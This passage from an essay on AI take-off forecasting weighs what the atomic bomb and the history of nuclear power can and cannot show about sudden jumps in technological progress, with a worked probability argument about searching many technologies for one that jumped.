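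The energy gap makes the first jump too large, while the lack of feedback makes later progress too slow. A model with both errors could get the total length of take-off about right and still be wrong about when the dangerous part would come. A model with neither error could give the same total, which is another example of equifinality.

### What one case can establish

The best defence of using nuclear history is that a single well-documented case can refute a claim that something is impossible. The atomic bomb, for example, disproves the claim that no technology important to governments can make more than a century's worth of progress at once. This holds even though people chose to study the bomb for its suddenness and the hydrogen bomb is not an independent case.

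This defence works only against absolute claims. Suppose one forecaster thinks 1% of technologies jump, another thinks 10% do, and a historian searches 1,000 technologies for one that jumped. If the technologies are independent, the historian will almost certainly find one whichever forecaster is right. Even at 1%, the chance of finding none is about 1 in 23,000. Finding the bomb therefore rules out a rate of zero but gives almost no reason to prefer 10% to 1%. Google DeepMind's plan claims only that large jumps are rare, so the bomb doesn't refute it.

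A single case can also show that a model has left something out. If a model can represent progress only as a smooth response to research spending, no choice of parameters will reproduce the 1945 gain in energy per kilogram. The model needs some way to represent a new physical process far more powerful than the old one. The nuclear power forecasts can correct a model in the opposite direction, by showing that it also needs to account for construction costs and public acceptance.

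If the nuclear cases reveal a mechanism that a model lacks, that is a good reason to add it to the model, but not to assume that it will operate in AI. A modeller who adds a switch that allows a new method to be thousands of times better than the old one still has to decide how likely the switch is to turn on. Evidence for that has to come from AI research, for example from how often a new training method has greatly outperformed the best existing one at the same cost.
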